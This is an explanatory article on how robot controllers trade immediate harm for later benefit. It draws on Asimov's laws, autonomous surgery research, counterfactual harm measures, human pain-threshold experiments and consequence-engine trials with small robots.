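# How robots weigh short-term harm against long-term benefit when choosing an action

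## What it means for a robot to accept harm now for benefit later

Some of the useful things a robot can do to a person hurt that person first. A surgical robot cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove something that would do more damage if left inside. A care robot that pushes someone out of the way of a falling shelf may bruise their arm, and an exercise machine that helps a stroke patient walk again leaves the patient tired and sore. In each case, the robot's controller (the software that controls the motors) accepts an *immediate harm*, meaning injury, pain, distress or loss that comes at once or within seconds, for a *later benefit*, which can be a gain or the avoidance of a greater harm.

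Robots that cut living tissue without a human hand on the instruments are still almost entirely confined to the laboratory. The surgical robots in ordinary hospital use are remote-controlled tools, and a surgeon makes every movement. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a study of kidney-tumour removal, counts only three earlier projects in which a machine cut out a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself, and lists ethical and regulatory concerns among the barriers. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-armed robot, cutting with electric current, removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. A surgeon told the system which stage of the operation it had reached and could take back control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a limit on the robot's joints stopped the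 arm at hand-over, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

### Why a ban on harm gives no clear answer

The best-known rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, and also forbids it to stand by while they get hurt. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders and the Third requires it to protect itself, with each law giving way to those above it. Researchers still use these laws, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints them in full among its hand-written rule sets for robots.

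Under Asimov's First Law, a surgical robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. When a patient has a diseased appendix, the first clause forbids the incision and the second forbids leaving the appendix in place. Both options break the law, and the law doesn't rank one clause above the other. Deleting the inaction clause, as Asimov's characters do in "Little Lost Robot", removes the contradiction, but the robot could then never operate on anyone.

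The same problem arises outside surgery. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, finds that the First Law, read literally, prohibits a driverless car from braking hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking gives the passengers whiplash. The car might not even leave the driveway, since traffic always carries some risk. Goodall notes that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device to expose the flaws of such a system. Ryan Calo, a law professor, adds in Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?* that a robot under a flat ban on causing harm could not drag an injured person out of a burning building, because being moved is painful.

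Rewording the ban can make the problem worse. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to improve robot behaviour, includes a rule that originally covered only physical harm. The revised rule bars any action that may cause physical, psychological or emotional harm, and requires the robot to prioritise prevention by how severe and how immediate the harm is. A surgical robot following it could not cut the patient or even frighten them. By immediacy alone, preventing today's incision would also take priority over preventing a ruptured appendix next week.

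A graded rule suits surgery better because it lets the robot cause a small harm to prevent a larger one. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) recasts the First Law as a preference. The designer gives the robot a target distribution over how much harm a person suffers, with more probability on low harm than on high harm. But the rule must still specify when to measure the harm. A minute after the first cut, the patient is worse off than if the robot had done nothing, but a month later she is probably much better off.

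In *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?*, a 2018 *Forbes* article, the philosopher Patrick Lin gives the example of a child who needs a cavity drilled. The drilling hurts, and she may tell her parent she hates her, but few people would say the parent harmed her by taking her to the dentist, because the long-term benefit far outweighs the pain. Lin argues that we should judge such cases by *net harm*, the harm left after subtracting the later benefit. On this reading, Asimov's First Law permits painful treatment like this. The law also becomes much harder to program, because calculating net harm may mean adding up "a huge range of future effects", so obeying it depends on how well the robot can forecast.

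### Who bears the harm and who gets the benefit

Accepting harm now for benefit later is easiest to defend when the person harmed is also the person who benefits, as when surgery scars a patient but preserves her health. These trades are the core of the subject. They isolate the problem of weighing the present against the future, because nobody has to decide whose welfare counts for more, and the person affected can often say in advance whether the trade is worth it.

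A person's say in whether she is harmed matters independently of whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Lin separates harming someone from wronging them. A boxer who knocks out an opponent's tooth with a fair punch harms him without wronging him, because both agreed to rules that allow it. Someone who secretly reads another person's diary and never uses what is in it wrongs the owner, arguably without harming her. A robot that keeps hurting a person over her protests, and without good reason, wrongs her. Lin allows that a parent has good reason to have a child's cavity treated despite the child's protests. It is much less clear that a robot could have good reason to override a competent adult's protests, even if it correctly forecast a net benefit.

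Harming one person to benefit another is different from harming someone for their own later benefit. Goodall imagines a car that minimises total injury and cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists. It will choose the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This reduces total injury, but the rider is hit because he took precautions, and he gets no later benefit in return. Asimov allowed trades between people when he added a "Zeroth Law" in 1985, which put the protection of humanity above the protection of any single human being. Medical ethics mostly rules out such trades. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) explains that the medical principle of *nonmaleficence*, that an agent should not directly cause harm, would not permit killing one person to save five. It may therefore be wrong to let a robot make choices between people, even if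 it handles the surgical case well.

A robot can also accept a small harm by allowing it rather than causing it. Suppose a household robot sees a child reach for a cup that is uncomfortably warm but not hot enough to burn. Letting her touch it gives her a brief fright but makes her more careful with the kettle next month. The First Law forbids allowing harm through inaction, so it requires the robot to step in. Hutler and colleagues object that the First Law blurs an important distinction in medical ethics between causing harm and failing to provide aid. They add that a robot may not be responsible for the risks that a competent adult chooses to run, because people need room to make their own decisions. The robot needs much the same forecast here as in surgery, but on most accounts allowing a harm requires less justification than causing it.

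### Choosing over time

*Action selection* is the step in which a controller picks one of the available actions. The *horizon* is how far into the future the robot predicts or plans before it picks. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the robot may meet, so it covers later actions as well as the first.

Engineers often write a problem of this kind as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Harm enters as a negative reward. The model assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a patient's earlier operations affect the forecast only if the designer has written them into the state. A *value function* then gives, for any state, the total reward that a policy can expect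 to earn from there onwards. For a policy π, a starting state *s* and a horizon of *H* steps, that is

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability.

A robot's choice can depend on its horizon, the number of steps it takes into account, even when the penalty for each harm stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has an inflamed appendix and the robot can operate or wait. Operating loses 10 points immediately for the wound and the pain, and carries a 5 per cent chance of a complication at the next step, which loses another 40. Waiting loses nothing immediately but carries a 60 per cent chance of a rupture at the next step, which loses 100. With a horizon of one step, operating scores −10 and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits. With a horizon of two steps, operating scores −10 + 0.05 × (−40)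 = −12 and waiting scores 0.6 × (−100) = −60, so the robot operates.

A robot that reasons this way ranks its options by their likely consequences. It could instead follow duties, which require or forbid certain kinds of action. A duty never to cut a person would rule out surgery altogether, while a duty never to cut without consent would rule it out only for patients who had not consented. Goodall observes that both approaches appeal to engineers because computers are good at following rules and maximising functions. He thinks neither is adequate alone, because any set of rules is incomplete and a machine that only maximises will sometimes do things most people find reprehensible, such as choosing to hit someone because they are wearing a helmet.

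The line between following a duty and comparing outcomes is less sharp in software than in philosophy. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that many ethical theories, especially consequentialist ones, amount to an ordering of options. For their demonstration, the researchers used Asimov's laws as a test code, "despite their obvious shortcomings". They turned the First Law, which reads like a duty, into a comparison of predicted outcomes that ranks one task above another if it keeps the human further from danger.

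### Where in the robot the trade can sit

Someone or something must weigh the harm against the benefit, and can do so at four points in a robot's design.

A robot's designer can decide in advance which harms it may cause for a later benefit. A surgical robot's program may list making the incision as a permitted action and nicking an artery as a forbidden one, which is close to how Hutler and colleagues think such a robot should regard the two. The robot then doesn't weigh harm against benefit while it works. Any machine's decisions are unavoidably made partly in advance. A human driver decides how to crash in the moment, whereas an automated car, as Goodall points out, acts on logic that a programmer wrote months or years before. Deciding in advance gives people time to debate and inspect the decision, but it requires the designer to foresee the situation.

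A robot can also make this trade in a separate module that checks its ordinary controller. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe a controller with three layers. The top layer sets goals ("deliver the package to room 221"), the middle layer breaks them into tasks such as opening a door, and the bottom layer turns tasks into movements of the arm and wrist. They add an "Ethical Layer" that checks proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out. This layer generates alternatives, predicts and scores their outcomes, and can overrule the controller. Roboticists also call a module that simulates and scores actions in this way a consequence engine. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a second Nao standing in for a human. When the "human" walked towards a spot the experimenters had designated as dangerous, the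 layer sent the robot to block the way, even after the "human" had ordered it to go somewhere else.

Because the layer is separate, engineers can test it without taking the rest of the robot apart, and can swap in different rules for different jobs. The experiment only partly illustrates accepting harm for benefit, though. The score counted how far each robot would end up from the danger, but the immediate harm of getting in a person's way didn't affect it, so the module had no harm to weigh against the rescue. A module that had to decide whether to knock the person over would need another term in its score.

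A planner, the part of the controller that works out a route or a sequence of moves, can do the weighing itself. Harm then counts while the robot is still composing its options, and does not have to wait for a check at the end. Goodall gives a primitive form of the sum for a car choosing among paths:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X).

X is the set of outcomes a path might lead to, s(x) is the severity of one outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The car picks the path with the lowest total. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because the severities put death, injury and property damage on one scale. The formula has no term for time, so a disability in ten years enters the sum alongside a whiplash injury now only if the designer has included outcomes that far ahead.

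Finally, a model can learn from examples how to trade harm against benefit, without containing a number for either. Yee and colleagues trained their policy on 849 recordings of surgery on four other rabbits. From the camera image and the positions of the instruments, it produces the next movements and a signal to switch the current on or off. In every recording, the surgeon had already weighed the harm of a burn against the benefit of a finished appendectomy, and the policy imitates the resulting actions.

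The current could fire only if the model's signal passed a threshold twice in succession, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. These are *hard limits*, conditions that people set beforehand and that no chosen action may break, whatever the benefit. The team also set pass marks for the model before it was used on a live animal. On recordings held back from training, it could fire the current wrongly at a rate of up to 0.05 and fail to fire it at a rate of up to 0.30. The model's rates were 0.019 and 0.032. The stricter limit on wrong firing seems to reflect a judgement that an unwanted burn is more harmful than a missed cut.

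The surgeon also kept the decision about when each stage of the operation should begin, because a separate predictor meant to recognise the stage from the video matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6 per cent of the steps under the policy's control.

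## Deciding which harms the robot may cause, and measuring them

Every burn destroys tissue, so the team behind the rabbit appendectomies had to decide which burns were wrong before they could cap the rate of wrong burns. The designer of any robot that may hurt people must also decide which harms are wrong before working on forecasting or planning, because a robot can only weigh harms it can measure.

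Hutler and colleagues set out this task for medical robots. They begin with the Partnership Principle, under which a person may work with an autonomous robot only if she reasonably believes that it won't break her own moral, professional or legal duties. A surgeon who must not harm patients needlessly can't escape that duty by having a robot operate. The principle may not apply when the stakes are tiny, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps someone's toe.

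### Listing the harms

A robot also needs what Hutler and colleagues call a *sphere of responsibility*, the range of harms it must avoid causing and, in some cases, prevent. The sphere depends on the robot's job and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for phoning emergency services if it can tell that someone has fallen. Taking on a task widens the sphere. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound has caused the infection that follows, even though leaving something behind looks like inaction. So a robot that has begun to cut can't assume that stopping is safe.

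Inside the sphere, the robot needs a *harm ontology*, a catalogue that links the features of objects to the ways people can get hurt. One member of the group is building one as a network of linked facts. A camera system recognises the objects and people in a room, and the network connects each object's properties to each person's vulnerabilities. The danger therefore depends on both the object and the person. For example, a pan of hot water on a low table is much more hazardous to a toddler than to her father.

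Designers can fill the catalogue in several ways. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, start from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe a mechanism and imply that the result is bad. Analysts then use a language model to help work out which objects, properties and conditions a robot would have to track to recognise each harm. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) starts from the things that need protection. It lists how each could be exposed to a hazard, such as a human arm to a moving motor, and then describes a chain of events that would cause the damage, such as a blocked sensor failing to detect a person.

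*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household robots, takes its list of hazards from safety standards. Five of its categories match those in an international guide to child safety: fire, heat, mechanical hazards and falls, electric shock, and chemicals. It adds damage to property because a companion guide also counts that as harm. It keeps hazards to property separate from hazards to people, which matters when a robot has to knock over a lamp to catch someone who is falling.

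Catalogues like these list what can go wrong, but one for a surgical robot must also list the damage the robot is meant to do.

### Is a correct incision a harm?

Hutler and colleagues propose that a robot's role should permit it to cause certain harms. Robots in general may not cut skin, but a surgical robot may do so during surgery. They also claim that the robot should regard a correct incision as "not a harm" and only a flawed incision as one. They distinguish this from the balancing a human doctor does when discussing treatment options with a patient. Yet a sentence earlier they call the same incision "an acceptable harm". The difference matters in software, because an acceptable harm still adds a penalty to an action and a non-harm adds none.

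A good reason to set the penalty at zero is that the patient and the surgeon have already weighed the wound against the benefit. A robot that repeated that judgment at every cut might stop with the abdomen open.

But scoring a harm as zero can distort the robot's choices. In the invented appendix case from the previous section, operating scored −12, including −10 for the wound, and a rupture scored −100. The robot therefore operates when the chance of a rupture is above 12 per cent. If the wound scores zero, operating scores −2 and the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The robot would then operate on a patient whose risk is 5 per cent, whereas it would wait if it counted the wound.

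This error disappears if people decide whether to operate and the robot only carries out the operation, but other errors remain. Suppose the robot can reach the appendix through a cut of 3 centimetres or one of 12, and both are correct by the textbook. A robot that counts neither cut as a harm has no reason to prefer the shorter one. The designer could write "no longer than necessary" into the definition of a correct incision, but would then be weighing the harm in advance and would have to foresee every case. Or suppose that, halfway through an operation, a tumour turns out to have spread too far to remove. Further cutting would not help the patient, but only a robot that still counts cuts as harm has a reason to stop.

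"Acceptable harm" is therefore the better description. The robot's role permits it to cut, but the harm of cutting still counts when it chooses how to cut and when to stop. Hutler and colleagues' own position seems to require this, since they hold the surgeon responsible for closing the incision and making sure it heals, which would be an odd duty if the incision did no damage.

### What consent adds

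The patient must also consent to the incision where she can. Her consent doesn't reduce the harm, but it lets her decide whether the wound is worth having and limits what the robot may do. Agreeing to have her appendix removed, for example, doesn't give the robot permission to remove an ovary that looks suspicious during the operation.

Consent fits most naturally into a controller as a hard limit. The robot cannot cut until someone records the patient's consent, and then it can cut only for the named procedure. If consent were a term in the robot's score, a large enough benefit could outweigh its absence, and the robot would operate on patients who had refused.

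People can also change their minds, and some machines allow for this better than others. In tests by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, a device pressed on volunteers' bodies only while they held a switch in its middle position. As soon as it hurt, they let go and the force stopped. An exercise robot could work the same way. A surgical robot can't, because the patient is unconscious and stopping halfway may be the most harmful option. A robot that may push people out of danger has to guess what they would agree to, because it can't ask for consent in the half-second before a shelf lands on someone.

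### Worse than what?

If a patient consents to a treatment and then dies, whether the treatment harmed her depends on what would have happened otherwise. A designer has to choose which alternative the robot should use for comparison.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a standard philosophical account into a formula. On that account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. They replace "without it" with a *default action* that the designer picks:

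harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))].

U is the utility, meaning how good an outcome is for the person, and E is an average, as before. Taking the larger of zero and the difference prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive. Doctors nonetheless prefer Treatment 1, which the formula explains by comparing each outcome with a default, here no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 of every 100 patients, because half of the 20 it kills would have lived without treatment.

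Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different figures for the same treatments. They replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms her if it causes her to fall below that level when an alternative would have left her better off. Since good treatments exist, they set the default at being cured. Treatment 2 then harms all 20 patients it kills, because it caused their deaths even if the disease would have killed them later. Treatment 1 harms the 16 patients (80 per cent of 20) who die after it but would have survived on Treatment 2. By the same arithmetic, leaving everyone untreated harms 46, if the effects of the treatments are independent of each other.

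| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Number harmed, by the method of Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Number harmed, by the method of Beckers and colleagues | 46 | 16 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. How much this matters depends on how heavily the robot penalises harm. Richens and colleagues have it maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the *harm aversion*, which the designer sets. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The robot would leave patients untreated rather than give them Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Such a value is plausible, because Richens and colleagues use values of up to 100 for a drug and consider a relatively large one appropriate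 in medicine.

The drug study also shows why harm aversion can be worthwhile. Using a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, Richens and colleagues found that the dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A somewhat lower dose could remove 90 per cent of the expected harm while giving up only 2 per cent of the benefit. If harm and benefit trade off similarly for exercise or surgical robots, accepting slightly less than the maximum benefit would spare people much harm.

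No single default action suits every robot. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who withholds the standard treatment with a passer-by who does the same. The doctor's natural default is to give the treatment, so she harms the patient, while the passer-by's is to do nothing, so he only fails to help. Choosing a robot's default is therefore another way of deciding what it is responsible for.

The choice of default can change whether a robot recommends surgery, even when its forecast stays the same. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable but uncured, an outcome worth 0.5. Surgery would either restore her to full health, worth 1, or kill her, worth 0. Suppose the risk of death is 5 per cent. If the default is full health, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so a robot that minimises harm recommends surgery. If she has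 grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.025, so the robot recommends the medication.

The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. An earlier paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), describes a car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Carrying straight on would have injured him more severely. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob, but its maker can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If this third option is included, the maker loses that defence. The paper's definition of harm shows that Bob and the maker disagree about which alternatives to include, but it doesn't settle who is right.

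Comparing options two at a time can also make a robot cycle through them. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with three ways to handle latent tuberculosis. With no treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extremely resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a moderately resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A robot that started with no treatment and kept switching to whatever harmed fewer people than its current choice would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which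 are worse than no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud favour comparing average utilities, which can't produce a circle. But Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 have the same average, because both save 80 patients in 100, so this method misses the distinction that doctors care about. Keeping one fixed default for all the options has a smaller drawback and also avoids the circle, because each option then gets a single score.

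Harm is also hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient if treated differently. A trial of either treatment would show 20 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 50 per 100 among untreated patients. From those figures alone, the number of people who died but would have lived untreated could be anything from 0 to 20. The designer has to know or assume how each treatment works to get 0 for one and 10 for the other.

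Measuring harm is also difficult when an action hurts someone now but helps them later. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train a policy on rewards from which they subtract, at every step, a penalty proportional to the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In their invented example, four patients each face two decisions. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and harms half of them on average, while surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms a quarter. The method measures harm by the outcome at that same step, so a cut that hurts today and helps next month counts as a harm today, and the benefit appears only in the later rewards. A designer may want immediate harm to count extra in this way, but a heavy enough penalty would stop the robot from performing surgery that leaves every patient better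 off in the end.

### Measuring pain and injury

All of these formulas need numbers for the harm itself. For physical contact, researchers have obtained some by having machines hit people.

In *Trk robota s človekom* ("Collision of a robot with a human"), Povše, Koritnik and colleagues (2010) at the University of Ljubljana used a small industrial robot to strike five men on the forearm. They first tried the blows on one of themselves and ruled out a pointed tool as too dangerous. The volunteers signed consent forms, and a medical ethics committee approved the study. Each man received 15 blows from a flat tool and 15 from a tool with an edge, in random order. After each blow, he rated the pain from 0 (none) to 100 (unbearable).

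The robot moved at up to 2 metres per second but braked before it reached the arm, with a target stopping point 10 to 30 millimetres below the surface of the skin. *Modelling the human-robot impact* (Uršič, Povše and colleagues, 2010) shows, for the same set-up, that a tool braking at a steady rate *a* and stopping at depth *h* touches the skin at a speed of √(2*ah*). For the hardest blows, with *a* at 5 metres per second squared and *h* at 30 millimetres, the contact speed is only about 0.55 metres per second.

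The researchers compared the pain with the *energy density* of each blow, which is the energy the soft tissue absorbs divided by the contact area. They measured that area from the print an inked tool left on the skin. The flat tool reached 0.09 joules per square centimetre and a top pain rating of 30 (mild), while the edged tool reached 0.375 and 44 (moderate). Earlier research had put the start of soft-tissue injury at 2.52 joules per square centimetre, so the edged tool caused moderate pain at about 15 per cent of the energy density that injures. Povše and colleagues conclude that pain should be a stricter criterion than injury when engineers design a shared workplace.

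Energy density predicted pain fairly well for the edged tool, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but only weakly for the flat one, at 0.31. Five men are also a small sample for setting a general limit, especially since men and women have different pain thresholds at some parts of the body. In a later round, according to TechNewsWorld, the robot struck each volunteer 18 times, and most again rated the pain as mild to moderate.

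Daily Maverick's *Scientists pull no punches in teaching robots to do no harm* points out that the experiment broke Asimov's First Law in order to help robots keep it. The experiment itself caused short-term harm for long-term benefit. Most of the benefit went to other people, so the volunteers' consent had to do more to justify the harm than a patient's consent does.

Results like these help set limits for industrial robots that work next to people. The main document is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, which sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a project of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that strain is accepted up to the pain threshold. The specification allows 160 newtons on the forearm when the robot clamps it, and twice that for a brief impact. The hardest Ljubljana blows stayed below 50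 newtons, and some still hurt. Pressure must be limited as well as force because an edge concentrates a modest force on very little skin.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's material on shared workspaces. DGUV (2019) reports that most of the original figures were provisional because the committee had no full set of verified values when it published the specification. Fraunhofer IFF has since tested volunteers by hitting them with a pendulum weighing 2 to 20 kilograms. It raised the pendulum's speed in steps, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the blow caused pain or, in a separate study, a bruise or swelling.

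Engineers can turn such measurements into hard limits on motion. *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* (2016) derives a "safety curve" from collisions between two robots and an artificial arm. The curve gives a robot's highest permitted speed based on its effective mass and the shape of whatever would hit the person.

*Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports that researchers at Fraunhofer consider the point where pain starts too low a limit, because it would make robots slow and less useful. Their argument accepts a little more pain for a later benefit, but it is weaker than the argument for surgery because the worker gets the bruise, while much of the benefit of a faster robot goes to the employer.

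### What the limits leave out

Contact limits don't account for benefit. They suit accidental bumps in a factory, where the person gains nothing from being hit. But a scalpel has to exceed any pressure limit based on pain, and a robot that shoves someone clear of a falling shelf may have to exceed the force limit. Such robots need a separate permission, similar to the surgical role, that specifies when they may exceed the ordinary limit and what rule applies instead.

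A pain threshold can also miss injuries that appear later. In the pendulum tests, Fraunhofer IFF left only seconds between blows when studying pain but more than seven days when studying injury, presumably because bruises and swelling take time to show and to heal. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes separate research into the energy density that causes bleeding under the skin. A limit for one contact is also little help in judging whether a knock that is harmless once would injure a worker's wrist if repeated 200 times a day.

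Some harms involve no force. Hutler and colleagues want the catalogue to include emotional, financial and reputational harm, and harm to dignity. They cite evidence that elderly patients become as attached to a robot dog as to a real animal, so a robot could distress such a patient without touching her. A care robot might stay well within every contact limit while lifting an undressed man, yet humiliate him by leaving the door open. No instrument measures humiliation the way a force sensor measures a blow, and designers who leave it out of the robot's score have in effect given it a weight of zero. If they include it, the rule that combines harms and benefits has to weigh humiliation against a bruise.

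### Should a robot make these trades at all?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), argue that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason about morality. One reason they examine is preventing harm, which they answer is a matter of safety that engineers can provide without any moral reasoning in the machine. The switch that volunteers held in the Fraunhofer tests, for example, reliably prevented harm without weighing one outcome against another. They conclude that companies should not develop such robots for sale until someone offers better reasons.

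Several researchers in the field replied together in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). They disagreed about most of the reasons being criticised, but all thought that the scientific study of such machines was worthwhile. This defence is modest, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins object mainly to commercial products. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), defend the machines more directly. They would also replace the blanket question with the narrower one of which kinds of moral machine are appropriate for which settings and purposes. Other roboticists add that a robot working among people will sometimes face a situation in which every option hurts someone. A controller that doesn't account for harm will still pick one, without regard to who gets hurt.

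The objection is strongest against a robot that calculates in the moment whether hurting someone is worthwhile. It is much weaker against contact limits or a list of permitted incisions, because people have made those trade-offs beforehand and the robot only applies them. Hutler and colleagues are closer to the critics here than their talk of ethics for robots suggests. They compare today's robots to rescue dogs, which can learn a simple rule such as saving children first but should not judge whose life to save. They would leave ethically complex tasks to trained professionals and have democratic institutions decide which trade-offs a robot may make.

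They also want a robot to call for a person's attention when it can't avoid a possible harm. This works when there is time, as in the rabbit operations, where the surgeon decided when each stage should begin. It fails in the case of Bob's car, which was going to crash in eight seconds. Beckers and colleagues describe a manufacturer's standard under which a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so someone had to decide in advance what the car should do. The robot also has to recognise that a harm is coming before it can hand over, so even a robot that leaves every hard choice to people needs the catalogue of harms and some way of predicting them.

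## Simulating the next few seconds before acting

A robot with a consequence engine can predict the harm its actions would do by simulating them first. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that did this twice a second and used the results to keep other robots out of a hole. The paper also gives a worked example in which a robot deliberately bumps into a person, causing a small harm, to prevent the much larger harm of her falling a few seconds later.

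### How the engine works

The engine first copies the present scene into the simulator. A tracking system supplies the positions of the robot, the people and the hazards. The simulator also contains a copy of the robot's control program, so the simulated robot reacts to obstacles much as the real one would.

The engine then simulates several seconds of each available action in turn, starting from the same scene each time, and records what happens to the robot and everyone near it. An *action evaluator* turns each outcome into two numbers, one for the danger to the robot and one for the danger to the human. The *safety/ethical logic* applies a rule to these numbers and passes the results to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks the action.

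The robot picks the action that leaves the human in the least danger. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it picks an action that is safe for itself.

To illustrate the rule, Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole. Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous), and a low-speed collision scores 4. The robot has four possible actions:

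| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |

A robot programmed only to protect itself would turn left or stand still. But the human's scores differ between actions, so the second part of the rule applies. The lowest score in her column is 4, for going right, so the robot goes right and bumps into her. If standing still is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues counts no harm here, because she would otherwise have ended up in the hole.

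In this example, adding the two columns gives the same answer as the published rule. Bumping her totals 8, while the other actions total 10 or 20. In his 2025 talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield describes the choice as the one with the lowest combined values. With other numbers, the two methods can disagree. If a collision scored 6 for each of them, the total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still and let her fall. The published rule would still have the robot bump her, because it compares only her scores, 6 and 10.

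The rule also treats the forecast as certain. Suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the person hasn't noticed the hole. If the robot stands still, her expected danger is 0.3 × 10 = 3, less than the 4 for a collision, so the robot should leave her alone. With these scores, a collision is worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent. A robot that ignores this chance would bump into everyone whose path seemed to lead to the hole, including people who were about to step around it.

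The first part of the rule also makes the robot protect itself if every action leaves the human at 10, because she is then "equally safe" in all of them. This is reasonable when nobody can help her, but if the simulator wrongly predicts that a rescue will fail, the robot may not try to save her.

### The trials with wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching. One, called A after Asimov, had the engine, and another, called H, stood in for the human. The "hole" was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A had the hole's location, but H didn't and drove straight at it. H turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected, so A could rescue it by getting in its way.

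An overhead camera system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulator because the e-puck's own computer wasn't powerful enough. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for about 30 actions of 10 seconds each. Each action was to drive to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's goal. H travelled about 70 centimetres in 10 seconds.

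Because there were so many actions, the team calculated the scores by formula. An action scored better the closer it took A to its goal. When the simulator predicted that H would fall, a second, stronger term favoured actions that took A towards H. The formula didn't penalise getting too close to another robot, because the infrared sensors already prevented collisions. Winfield says in his 2025 talk that the 4 in the table really stood for obstacle avoidance, with "no collision at all". So the trials tested whether a robot could foresee a fall and prevent it at some risk to itself, but not whether it could judge that a bump was worth inflicting.

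In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, A left its route to intercept H, turned H away from the hole in every run, and then continued to its goal. The engine predicted H's path as a straight line at constant speed. Real e-pucks don't drive perfectly straight, but the engine restarted its simulation from the latest positions every half second, so the error shrank as A approached H.

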